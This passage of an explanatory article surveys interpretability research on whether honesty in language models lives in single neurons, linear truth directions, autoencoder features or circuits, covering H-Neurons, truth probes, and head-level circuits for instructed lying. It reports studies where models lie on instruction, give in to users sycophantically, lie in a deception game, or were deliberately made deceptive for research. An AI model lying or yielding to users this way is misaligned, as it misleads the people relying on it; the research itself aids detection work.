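The second term is a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer neurons in use. Gao and colleagues called the neurons with positive weights "H-Neurons". These made up less than 0.1% of the neurons in every model, and about one in 100,000 in Llama-3.3-70B.

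The researchers compared each classifier with one that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They tested both on sets of answers, half of which were hallucinations, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows the percentage of answers that each classifier judged correctly in four of the six models. One of the questions about invented things was who manufactures "volor pri octacap", a medicine that doesn't exist.

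| Model | Trivia: random neurons | Trivia: H-Neurons | Invented things: random neurons | Invented things: H-Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 91.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 | 83.6 | 58.2 | 95.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1 | 70.1 | 50.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4 | 82.7 | 69.6 | 96.7 |

Across six models and four sets of questions, H-Neurons beat random neurons in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where the H-Neurons did worse than guessing. In that model, the neurons that detect wrong answers about real things don't detect made-up answers about invented ones, so they fail the test of invariance. In Mistral-7B, random neurons were already correct in 80.9% of cases, so the signal was not confined to a few neurons.

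Gao and colleagues studied what the neurons do by multiplying their activations by factors from 0 to 3 and testing the models in four ways. They asked questions with false premises, such as one about cats' feathers, and questions about passages that contained false information. They also responded to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and made harmful requests worded to get around the models' safety training.

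Raising the neurons' activity generally made the models accept more false premises, repeat more false information, abandon more correct answers and give more harmful replies. Lowering it generally had the opposite effect. One exception was Gemma-3-4B, which abandoned more correct answers as the activity rose, then fewer as it rose further.

Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons represent a general tendency to comply. A model that invents a manufacturer for a medicine that doesn't exist, for example, gives the user the kind of answer they asked for. If this is right, the neurons respond to hallucinations but code for something broader. Treating them as a signal of falsehood would repeat the mistake that Lee and colleagues exposed in brain scans, where a classifier trained on lies picked up selfishness.

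Of the four tests, the one most relevant to honesty is the one in which the user objects to a correct answer. A model that gives in may be lying to please the user, but the objection might also have made it less sure of its answer, and the experiment doesn't distinguish these cases. The wrong answers used to find the neurons are even less informative about honesty, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times may represent it as true.

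These neurons may not be specifically for compliance. Classifiers trained on the finished models also worked on their base versions, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. The neurons' weights also changed little during the later training. Perhaps they begin as part of whatever makes a network keep writing fluently when it lacks the facts, and compliance is one result.

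### Are these neurons special?

Three teams re-examined H-Neurons in 2026. All three could detect hallucinations from neurons' activity, but they doubt that the selected neurons have a unique role.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to two small Google models. Using only eight neurons of Gemma 3 4B, they detected false answers to biomedical questions with an AUROC of 0.974. Nine neurons gave 0.811 on trivia, but four gave only 0.628 on questions from web searches.

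They then checked whether other neurons would also have worked. Sparse regression selects almost arbitrarily among neurons that carry the same information. Suppose two neurons always have equal activations, and a good prediction needs a total weight of 2. The penalty is 2λ whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets a weight of 1, so tiny accidents in the data determine which neuron the method keeps.

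This seems to have happened. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across the three sets of questions, 19 correlated more strongly than 0.7 with at least one neuron the method left out. When the team used a different penalty, which spreads weight over similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection still ranked near the top. No neuron was selected for all three sets. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 came closest to being a recurring H-Neuron. The method chose it for trivia and biomedical questions in Gemma, and for biomedical questions in the other model. Cavus and colleagues did not test the effect of turning off that neuron alone.

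In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested the redundancy more directly, on medical questions. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on selected neurons had an AUROC of 0.863, and one on 500 randomly chosen neurons had 0.859. The other three models showed the same pattern. Selected neurons did better only in small sets, mainly of fewer than 50, and the advantage was gone by about 300 neurons.

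This explains how Gao and colleagues could find such a large difference between H-Neurons and random ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, their H-Neurons made up 0.002% of about 459,000 neurons, or roughly nine. Nine selected neurons carry much more of the signal than nine random ones, but that doesn't mean the rest of the network lacks it. Similarly, the choice of respondents matters much more in a poll of nine people than in a poll of 500.

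Neurons chosen to predict errors in one subject often fail to predict them in another. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on each of six kinds of task in five models and tested each classifier on the other five kinds. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a task and 0.563 across tasks. In one model, a classifier trained on computer code scored 0.210 on moral questions, which means that the activity associated with errors about code tended to accompany correct answers about morality.

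Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge have different hallucination neurons. But they counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, so their tasks may exaggerate the differences. A model that misjudges the mood of a sentence about finance, or misses a security flaw in a program, hasn't necessarily invented anything. Cavus and colleagues used only factual questions, and each of their classifiers had an AUROC of at least 0.626 on every other set, even when the sets shared no selected neurons. Different neurons therefore seem to carry some of the same signal.

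The three teams also tried to reduce errors by changing the neurons' activity, with little success:

- Vaddi and Vaddi set H-Neurons to zero in three models, and the rate of hallucination changed by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance.
- Vankadaru and colleagues tried 16 combinations of models and medical datasets, and found no reliable way to control hallucination by changing the neurons most associated with it.
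- Cavus and colleagues suppressed nine H-Neurons in Gemma, and accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%.

The drop in accuracy is the opposite of what one would expect if H-Neurons caused hallucinations. Suppressing random neurons in the same layers also reduced accuracy, to 48.2%, so less than half of the drop was specific to H-Neurons. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the scoring counted refusals as wrong. A model that admitted ignorance instead of guessing would have become more honest but scored lower.

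These results don't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured compliance when they scaled the neurons. Changing how readily a model complies with a user need not change the facts it has stored. Gao and colleagues also warn that suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control hallucinations effectively.

### Neurons that rank answers

Liu, Huang and colleagues found a different kind of signal in single neurons (*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, 2026). They gave models a question followed by each possible answer in turn, and noted which answer activated each neuron most. For most neurons, this was the correct answer no more often than chance. For a few, it was the correct answer far more often than chance, and for others the correct answer tended to produce the lowest activation. On science questions with eight choices, one neuron's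 activation could be used to pick the correct answer about 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

That is impressive for one neuron among hundreds of thousands, but it is still wrong nearly two-thirds of the time. The signal is also relative to the question. Liu and colleagues found the best neuron for a set of two-choice questions and pooled its activations across the set, and the values for true and false answers overlapped heavily. For example, the activations might be 5 for the true answer and 3 for the false one on one question, but 2 and 1 on the next. The true answer has the higher activation both times, but no single threshold would separate true answers from false ones.

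These neurons therefore can't recognise a truth by passing a threshold, as Bowers's grandmother cell recognises a person. A monitor that used them would need a plausible alternative to compare with each answer. Liu and colleagues also looked at which words each neuron's output vector favoured, and found no connection to truth. They get a better detector by combining the votes of many such neurons, so their method doesn't depend on any single one.

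### What would count as an honesty neuron

Groups of this size can be compatible with the single-neuron view. Lettvin imagined 18,000 mother cells, each of which responded to the mother on its own. A set of 35 or more truth neurons is different if each neuron is only weakly informative and the set works because a researcher combines them. Li and colleagues required a neuron to stand out on only 40% of questions, so someone watching just one of these neurons would learn little about whether a particular answer was true.

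A defender of the single-neuron view could fairly say that none of these experiments looked for honesty. Li and Liu and their colleagues compared true answers with false ones, and the studies of H-Neurons compared correct answers with errors. Bowers made a similar complaint about experiments with strangers' faces.

A better experiment would hold the answer constant and vary whether it was a lie. A researcher could compare cases in which a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney because it was instructed to lie with cases in which another version of the model gives the same answer because it learned the wrong fact. An honesty neuron should activate differently in the two cases. The difference should also appear for other facts, in other languages, and when the model lies to please a user without being instructed to. Suppressing or activating the neuron should change whether the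 model's answers match what it represents as true, while leaving its answers to neutral questions unchanged.

The single-neuron view currently offers limited help with dishonesty, because no one has found a neuron whose weights an engineer could change with good reason to expect a lasting improvement in honesty. A few neurons can detect errors with little compute, but engineers would have to choose them again for each new subject. Turning down H-Neurons may make a model less likely to give in to users, though nobody has shown that this makes it more honest in general.

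A classifier built on H-Neurons measures activity along a direction in which nearly all the weights are zero. If a few hundred random neurons carry the same signal, there is little reason to require those zeros rather than use a direction spread across many neurons.

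## The case for a linear direction

A weighted sum of many neurons' activations can carry a strong signal even if no single neuron does. In *Representation Engineering*, researchers had a model do the same tasks honestly and dishonestly, recorded its activations, and found a vector that distinguished the two. *The Road To Honest AI*, an essay about the paper for general readers, says they looked for a vector rather than an honesty neuron because models don't store concepts in single neurons. That is too strong as a general rule, given the entity cells for Obama and Paris, but nobody has found such a cell for honesty.

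### Pooling weak signals

Suppose that each neuron's activation is, on average, 0.1 standard deviations higher for true statements than for false ones. If the activations follow a bell curve with the same spread in both cases,

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the gap in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For one neuron, d is 0.1 and the AUROC is 0.53, barely better than guessing.

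Adding up the activations of n such neurons makes the gap n times as large. If the neurons vary independently, the spread becomes only √n times as large, so d grows to 0.1 × √n. For 400 neurons, d is 2 and the AUROC is 0.92.

The independence assumption matters a great deal. It means that within the set of true statements, and within the set of false ones, one neuron's activity can't be used to predict another's. Real neurons often vary together, for example because they all respond to the topic. The last column below shows the effect of a correlation of just 0.05 between every pair of neurons.

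| Neurons pooled | AUROC if independent | AUROC if every pair correlates at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 400 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

A probe with well-chosen weights can sometimes avoid this limit. If truth raises the activity of half the neurons and lowers that of the other half, while topic raises them all equally, subtracting one half's activity from the other's removes the effect of topic and keeps the effect of truth.

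Vankadaru and colleagues found that carefully chosen neurons lost their advantage over random ones in groups of about 300. Pooling would explain this result, but not why a network would spread a signal so widely.

### More features than units

One reason might be lack of space. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Sharkey and colleagues review, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, as long as each feature is rarely active. A small example has two units and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

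- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network takes the weighted sum along its direction and treats negative results as zero. If only A is active, the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which correctly identifies A. If A and B are both active, the units hold (0.5, 0.87) and the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The signals for A and B are weaker but still correct. If all three features are active, their vectors cancel to (0, 0), the same values the units hold when no feature is active. This is the superposition catastrophe again, and it is why the features must rarely be active together.

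Larger spaces have much more room. A space with d dimensions has only d directions that are all exactly perpendicular, but vastly more that are nearly so. Researchers measure the overlap between two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random directions, it is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.011 for the 8,192 entries of Llama-3.3-70B's residual stream. If overlaps of up to 0.1 are acceptable, which means angles within six degrees of a right angle, a standard argument shows that at least

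e^(d × 0.1² / 4)

directions fit, which is more than 700 million for this model.

Features that are active at the same time interfere with one another. In a space of d dimensions, k other features active at the same strength add noise of about √(k/d) times the signal to the reading of any one feature. If d is about 8,000, the noise is 0.11 of the signal with 100 other active features and about as large as the signal with 8,000.

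If features outnumber units, most units have to take part in several features. We would then expect polysemantic neurons, perhaps in the hippocampus as well as in language models. But Sharkey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the hypothesis is fundamentally right or only useful. They also distinguish a strong claim, that networks represent all concepts as directions, from a weak claim that they represent some concepts this way. The strong claim is false for some models. The view that honesty is a direction needs only the weak claim, provided honesty is one of those concepts.

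Truth also fits the hypothesis less well than Obama does. A truth feature might be active much of the time, because nearly every factual sentence is true or false, whereas few sentences are about Obama.

### A grandmother cell in rotated coordinates?

The difference between a unit and a direction can depend on the coordinates a researcher uses to describe the network. Suppose honesty raises two entries of a vector equally, so its direction is (0.71, 0.71). If the researcher rotates the axes by 45 degrees, the same direction becomes (1, 0), and a single unit carries the whole signal.

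Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that every component of a transformer reads from the residual stream and writes to it through a matrix of weights. An engineer could rotate the stream, adjust all the matrices to match, and get a model with identical outputs. The stream therefore has no preferred axes, and "one unit" and "one direction" can describe the same model.

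An MLP layer has preferred axes because each neuron applies its own nonlinearity. Suppose two neurons have inputs 1 and −1, and the nonlinearity replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the nonlinearity leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The two results differ, so the layer's computation depends on which axes the nonlinearity acts along.

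In practice, the residual stream has some preferred axes, although the mathematics suggests it should have none. Some of its entries reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In a model with 200 million parameters, Elhage and colleagues found such outliers in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 entries in a typical layer. When they trained models whose components used different coordinates from the stream, the outliers disappeared from the stream and the models performed just as well. They suspected that the cause was Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this with a small model that had no preferred axes when trained with a simpler algorithm. The axes are therefore a by-product of training, and there is no reason to expect a signal for truth or honesty to line up with one.

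A direction for honesty would be like a grandmother cell in that one number would carry the signal. But a researcher can turn any direction into an axis, even a meaningless one, so the direction would still have to pass the tests of selectivity and invariance for the comparison to hold. Under superposition, there are also more features than units, so no rotation can give every feature its own unit. In the example with three features, rotating the axes can align one unit with B, but then A and C are each spread over both units.

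The comparison is even weaker for brains. A brain cell fires when its input passes a threshold, so it resembles an MLP neuron more than an entry in the residual stream. A "rotated" grandmother cell would be a pattern across many cells, so Lettvin's surgeon would have had no particular cells to remove.

### Finding a truth direction

The simplest way to find a truth direction is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. Another is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights w and a constant b until

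1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) points out that the difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions. The best direction for detecting a signal may then be the wrong one for changing it. Suppose that truth raises only the first of two units, while a change of topic raises or lowers both equally. The difference of means is (1, 0), the direction in which truth changes the activations. Logistic regression moves towards (1, −1), which is a better detector because subtracting the second unit cancels the effect of topic. But adding (1, −1) to the activations would also lower the second unit, which truth doesn't affect.

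Both methods need labelled statements, and people can't label a statement if they don't know whether it is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, developed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. They took yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and wrote each one out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". They recorded the model's activations for both versions and subtracted the average for each answer, so that the words "Yes" and "No" would not themselves separate the two groups. Then they looked for a direction that gave each version a probability of being true, and minimised

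[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term penalizes the two probabilities for not adding up to 1, since exactly one of the answers is true. The second keeps the method from giving every answer a probability of 0.5. If p(yes) is 0.9 and p(no) is 0.2, the two terms add up to 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both probabilities are 0.5, the terms add up to 0.25.

Across ten sets of questions and five models, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. In a test more relevant to honesty, Burns and colleagues placed a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, which lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. Their method still scored 83.8% on that model's activations, so the activations still contained information about the right answer even though the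 model was giving more wrong answers. However, the test is limited because the wrong examples greatly affected only this model.

The method can't tell which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, which slightly inflates the reported accuracy. A more serious problem is that other properties satisfy the same formula. If a user has a firm opinion on each question, "the user agrees with this answer" is also true of exactly one answer in each pair. A detector that learned the user's opinion instead of the truth would label sycophantic lies as true and honest disagreement as false. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes more generally that the most prominent feature left after removing "Yes" and "No" may not be knowledge.

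Marks and Tegmark used Meta's Llama 2 models to compare all three methods on simple statements about the locations of cities, Spanish translations and the relative size of numbers. They included negated statements to separate what is true from what is likely to appear in text. After "The city of Paris is not in", for instance, the largest model gave "France" the highest probability of any country.

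In the larger models, the directions often separated true statements from false ones on new subjects. Directions learned from comparisons of numbers, for example, classified Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. But the directions sometimes differed between kinds of statement. Those for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" pointed opposite ways in the 13-billion-parameter model but the same way in the 70-billion-parameter model.

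They then tested whether the models used these directions. They added a direction to the activations for a false translation, or subtracted it for a true one, and measured how far the model's true-or-false answer shifted. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident in the wrong answer as it normally is in the right one. The directions in the first three rows came from statements about cities and the negations of those statements, and the direction in the last row came from nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings.

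| Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Difference of means, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The three truth directions were about equally accurate as detectors, but the difference of means generally had the largest effect on the model. One reason for caution is that the direction in the last row, which had nothing to do with facts, still changed the verdicts considerably. Marks and Tegmark ran this test on Spanish translations, where a statement's truth and its probability as text had a 0.95 correlation, so some of the effect may come from plausibility.

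They also deliberately left deception out of their study. Their results are good evidence that large models represent whether a simple statement is true. A model needs that representation in order to lie, but it is not the same as honesty. *The Road To Honest AI* blurs this distinction when it concludes that models are lying whenever they hallucinate, because activity along the honesty vector falls when they do. In one of its examples, activity also fell while a model was truthfully reporting its grade, a D. The model had assigned D a probability of 39.8% and C 37.3%. The researchers suggested it was considering a lie, but the dip might equally reflect uncertainty.

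### How training could produce a truth direction

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that a network trained to predict text develops a truth direction, even though some of its training text is false, because the direction improves prediction. In their account, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat.

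Their statistical evidence for this is weak. They used news articles in which annotators had marked 2.1% of events as certainly false, and found that two events in the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict. But the annotators marked an event as false if the article presented it as not having happened, so "The plane did not crash" would count even if the sentence were true.

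Their toy model is more informative because it shows how such a direction could form. Each training example has two subjects and two attributes, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that works out from the first pair whether the example is truthful can predict the last attribute better. With many possible attributes, the most it can gain is

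−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits of information per example. This is 1 bit if half the examples are truthful, and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The network has one attention layer, which adds up contributions from the tokens so far, and a normalisation step, which divides the resulting vector by its length. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. "France" adds 1 to an entry for Paris and subtracts 1 from an entry for France.
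2. "Paris" does the reverse, so after "France, Paris" everything cancels.
3. "Rome" adds 1 to an entry for Italy and subtracts 1 from an entry for Rome. After "France, Rome" nothing cancels, and four entries of size 1 remain.
4. Suppose the vector also has one entry that is always 1. The true example then has length 1, and the false one has length √5, or 2.24. Dividing by length leaves the constant entry at 1 in the true example but shrinks it to 0.45 in the false one.

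A probe can now separate true from false examples from that one entry, because normalisation has turned a difference in length into a difference along a direction. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that their toy model has no linear separation without normalisation. Normalisation also makes the network's next prediction more confident after a true pair than after a false one.

The researchers trained all the weights of a similar network on data in which 99% of the examples were truthful. The network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. When every example was truthful, the direction never appeared. Small transformers trained on simple English facts also memorised first and developed the direction later.

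The researchers checked part of the theory on Llama-3-8B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text. Putting two false sentences before a factual one, instead of two true sentences, reduced the probability of the right answer by a factor of 4.55. This fits the theory, but a model that only imitates the preceding text would behave similarly. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one of several possible ones.

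In the toy model, "true" means the attribute that most often follows a subject in training. A real model that learned this way could therefore represent a common misconception as true. The direction registers a mismatch between the text and the model's memory no matter who wrote the text, so a dishonesty detector would also need information about who is making the assertion.

### Sparse autoencoders

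Rotation can't give every feature its own unit, but a larger set of units might. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector h as a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct h from the list. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the two steps as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

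ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

where σ is a nonlinearity that sets many entries to zero, ĥ is the reconstruction, and the W and b terms are learned weights. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (penalty for active entries in z)

so that the autoencoder reconstructs h accurately while using few entries. Each entry of z has its own direction in the original space, which researchers call a feature. In the earlier example with two units, a successful autoencoder would have three entries, one each for A, B and C. It would have recovered a localist code from a distributed one, although the localist units would belong to the autoencoder and not to the model.

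Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, includes one that seems to concern honesty. It is one of an autoencoder's 16,384 features and comes from the middle of Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model. It is active on about 0.4% of tokens and promotes the words "honest", "straight", "honesty" and "truth", and words for "straight" in Vietnamese and Chinese. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled it "honest and revealing statements" based on examples.

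This feature is spread widely over the entries of Gemma's residual stream, which the page calls "neurons". The most closely aligned entry holds only 0.3% of the direction's total weight. There are 2,048 entries, so a perfectly even spread would give each one about 0.05%. But there is little reason to expect features to align with individual entries of the residual stream, so the 0.3% figure doesn't rule out an MLP neuron that writes along the same direction.

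A feature that promotes the word "honest" also need not be active when the model is being honest, since a dishonest person may use the word more than most people. The autoencoder was trained on web pages, which may make it less likely to contain a feature for lying to a user. Similarly, Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had them.

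### Deception features in use

Two teams adjusted deception features in Llama-3.3-70B, using dictionaries from the company Goodfire, and got very different results.

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) mainly studies when models claim to be conscious, but it also tests whether features for deception and role-play affect answers to TruthfulQA. The model's average truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and suppression gave the higher score in 28 of 29 question categories. Berg and colleagues suggest that the features may belong to a general honesty axis.

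The difference is large and consistent, but it is between suppressing the features and amplifying them. It could arise because amplification made the model worse, even if suppression made it no better than usual. TruthfulQA measures whether answers are true, so a higher score could mean fewer lies or fewer mistakes.

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested lying more directly, with a game in which the model secretly leads one team and can win by claiming to belong to the other. All 38 models lied at least once. In Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, and none of the changes stopped the lying. One of these features was labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", the same label as a feature in Berg and colleagues' set. Adjusting a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. In one of Google's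 Gemma models, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were mostly inactive while the model lied.

The results from DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that a feature's label does not reliably indicate what the feature does. Features that respond to stories about deception could easily be inactive when the model itself deceives. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary, and a game that rewards lying may lead a model to treat its false claim as part of a role.

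Searching without labels has worked better. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* found 43 features whose activity differed between concealing and confessing replies from a model that Anthropic had made deceptive for research. The difference appeared only when the analysis excluded the user's messages. Some of the features came from the deceptive training, while others reflected ordinary language patterns that the training had strengthened. These results are evidence that concealment and confession differ detectably inside the model, but not that a single unit represents honesty.

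If autoencoders isolated honesty, probes should detect lies better from autoencoder features than from raw activations. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested this on one layer of Gemma-2-27B, with a dictionary of 131,072 features. They trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. The last two columns show a more favourable test, in which they trained and tested each probe on the same kind of lie, using activations from after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" All figures are AUROCs.

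| Kind of lie | Raw activations | Autoencoder features | Raw, same kind of lie | Features, same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing wrong answers to harmful questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Changing to the autoencoder's coordinates made little difference, keeping most of the information about lying but not making it easier to find. The much larger gap between the first two columns and the last two comes partly from poor transfer between kinds of lie.

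Autoencoders can still help to take a truth direction apart. If feature i has activity fᵢ and direction dᵢ, a probe's score is approximately

w·h ≈ sum of fᵢ × (w·dᵢ)

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer falsely. They ranked features twice, first by how closely each aligned with the probe, then by how strongly small changes in it affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though chance would predict fewer than one.

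Removing 16 of the features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random features changed 1%. The probe therefore relies on many features that have little effect on the model's answer. Even the features that do affect the answer don't seem to control honesty. Removing the shared features changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the model became no more accurate. These features seem to push the model towards answering "True", whether or not that answer is honest.

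### Different dictionaries from the same data

The features may also belong to the particular autoencoder rather than to the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on the same activations from Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the autoencoders shared only 30% of their features.

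Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement among 96 autoencoders they trained on GPT-2, an older and smaller model, with dictionaries an eighth of that size. On average, a feature from one autoencoder had a close match in about 75% of the others. Many features reappeared in nearly every autoencoder, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activations, and the unstable ones tended to respond to details of spelling and punctuation.

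As a group, the unstable features covered much the same part of the space each time, so they were not just noise. Suppose activity varies within a plane. One autoencoder might describe the plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both pairs describe the same plane, even though they have no direction in common.

Some of this instability may come from the method. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that classical dictionary learning, an older family of methods with the same aim, often recovers the same features each time. For now, though, researchers can't treat a dictionary as the one correct list of a model's features, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes.

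A deception feature is stronger evidence if it reappears in dictionaries trained from different starting weights. If only the plane containing it reappears, honesty might be a combination of several directions with no natural unit among them. That would count against treating an autoencoder feature as a hidden grandmother cell, but a probe could still read the signal because it needs only a weighted sum of activations, not the right dictionary.

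A direction gives less guidance to an engineer who wants to change the model permanently. It describes a signal at one point in the residual stream, and any number of attention heads and neurons in earlier layers may have helped write that signal.

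## The case for circuits spread across the network

A probe measures honesty at one point in the network, but a model takes several steps to produce an answer. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and tells the model to lie, the model has to recall Canberra, take account of the instruction, choose a false answer and write it. An honest answer takes most of the same steps, and the model may also have to judge whether it knows the answer. On the circuit view, honesty is a property of this whole computation and isn't located in any single part of it.

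### Three meanings of "distributed"

Researchers may call a computation distributed for any of three reasons:

- It is diffuse: very many components each make a small contribution.
- It is redundant: two or more routes can each do the job alone.
- It is sequential: a few specialised components work in turn, each using the results of the one before.

Researchers can use ablation to tell these apart. Suppose a lie depends on two components, A and B. The table shows how much of the lie disappears when a researcher removes one or both.

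| Kind of computation | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse (each supplies half) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Redundant (either is enough) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sequential (B needs A's output) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two single losses add up to 1 if the computation is diffuse, 0 if it is redundant and 2 if it is sequential.

The diffuse and redundant cases are harder to tell apart when there are hundreds of components, because removing any one component does almost nothing in either case, so researchers have to remove larger groups. In a diffuse system, the loss grows steadily as they remove more components, and removing a random group does about as much damage as removing any other, whereas in a redundant system the loss stays near zero until they remove the last route.

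### Lying on instruction

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) looked for the components behind the simplest kind of lie. They asked Llama-2-70B-chat to judge easy statements as true or false, and told it either to be honest or to lie. On scientific facts, it was right 96.2% of the time when told to be honest and 4.4% when told to lie. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score this low means the model computed the correct answer and then reversed it.

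To find where this happened, they copied the outputs of attention heads from honest runs into lying runs, five layers at a time. Copying the outputs from layers 19 to 23, out of 80, raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. They then left out each of the 320 heads in those layers, one at a time. Only 46 made any difference on 50 test statements. Copying just those 46 raised accuracy on the full set of scientific facts to 83%, more than copying all 320 had.

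The 46 heads are 0.9% of the heads in the model. If every head contributed equally to the lie, they would account for about 1% of it. By the patching ratio, they accounted for

(83.0 − 4.4) / (96.2 − 4.4) = 0.86

so this lie depends on a small circuit much more than on a diffuse one. The result was less consistent on other topics. With the same instructions, the ratio was 0.81 for statements about cities but only 0.33 for statements about inventions. With another lying instruction and a different opening to the reply, the patched model was right at least 89% of the time on all six topics.

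The circuit has only 46 heads, but its activity is spread across the text and the network's layers. When Campbell and colleagues copied the heads' outputs only at the last token, accuracy on scientific facts reached just 8.8%, compared with 70.4% for the last 15 tokens, so the heads must act at several points in the text. Much later layers, mainly 45 to 75, contributed most to raising the probability of the final answer. The model seems to estimate the truth first, then reverse it, and then write the result.

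*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) describes some of the steps Llama-3.1-8B takes when it lies. One prompt told the model to lie about the capital of Australia. The researchers applied the model's final output step to its middle layers at the few formatting tokens between the user's question and the model's reply. These layers already favoured "Sydney" or "Melbourne" before the reply had begun.

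The researchers then blocked attention between particular tokens to find which connections the lie depended on. The model moved information about the subject, "Australia", to the formatting tokens at around layer 10, and information about the instruction to lie at around layers 11 and 12. At around layer 13, it moved the result to the last token before the reply. The order of the first two steps is uncertain because the researchers blocked five layers at a time. When the model told the truth, it did not use the formatting tokens in this way.

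Setting 12 of the model's 1,024 heads to zero reduced lying to the rate at which the model made mistakes anyway. This counts against a diffuse mechanism, but it doesn't rule out redundancy, since the researchers removed the 12 heads together and some could be backups for others.

### A reversal that isn't only for lies

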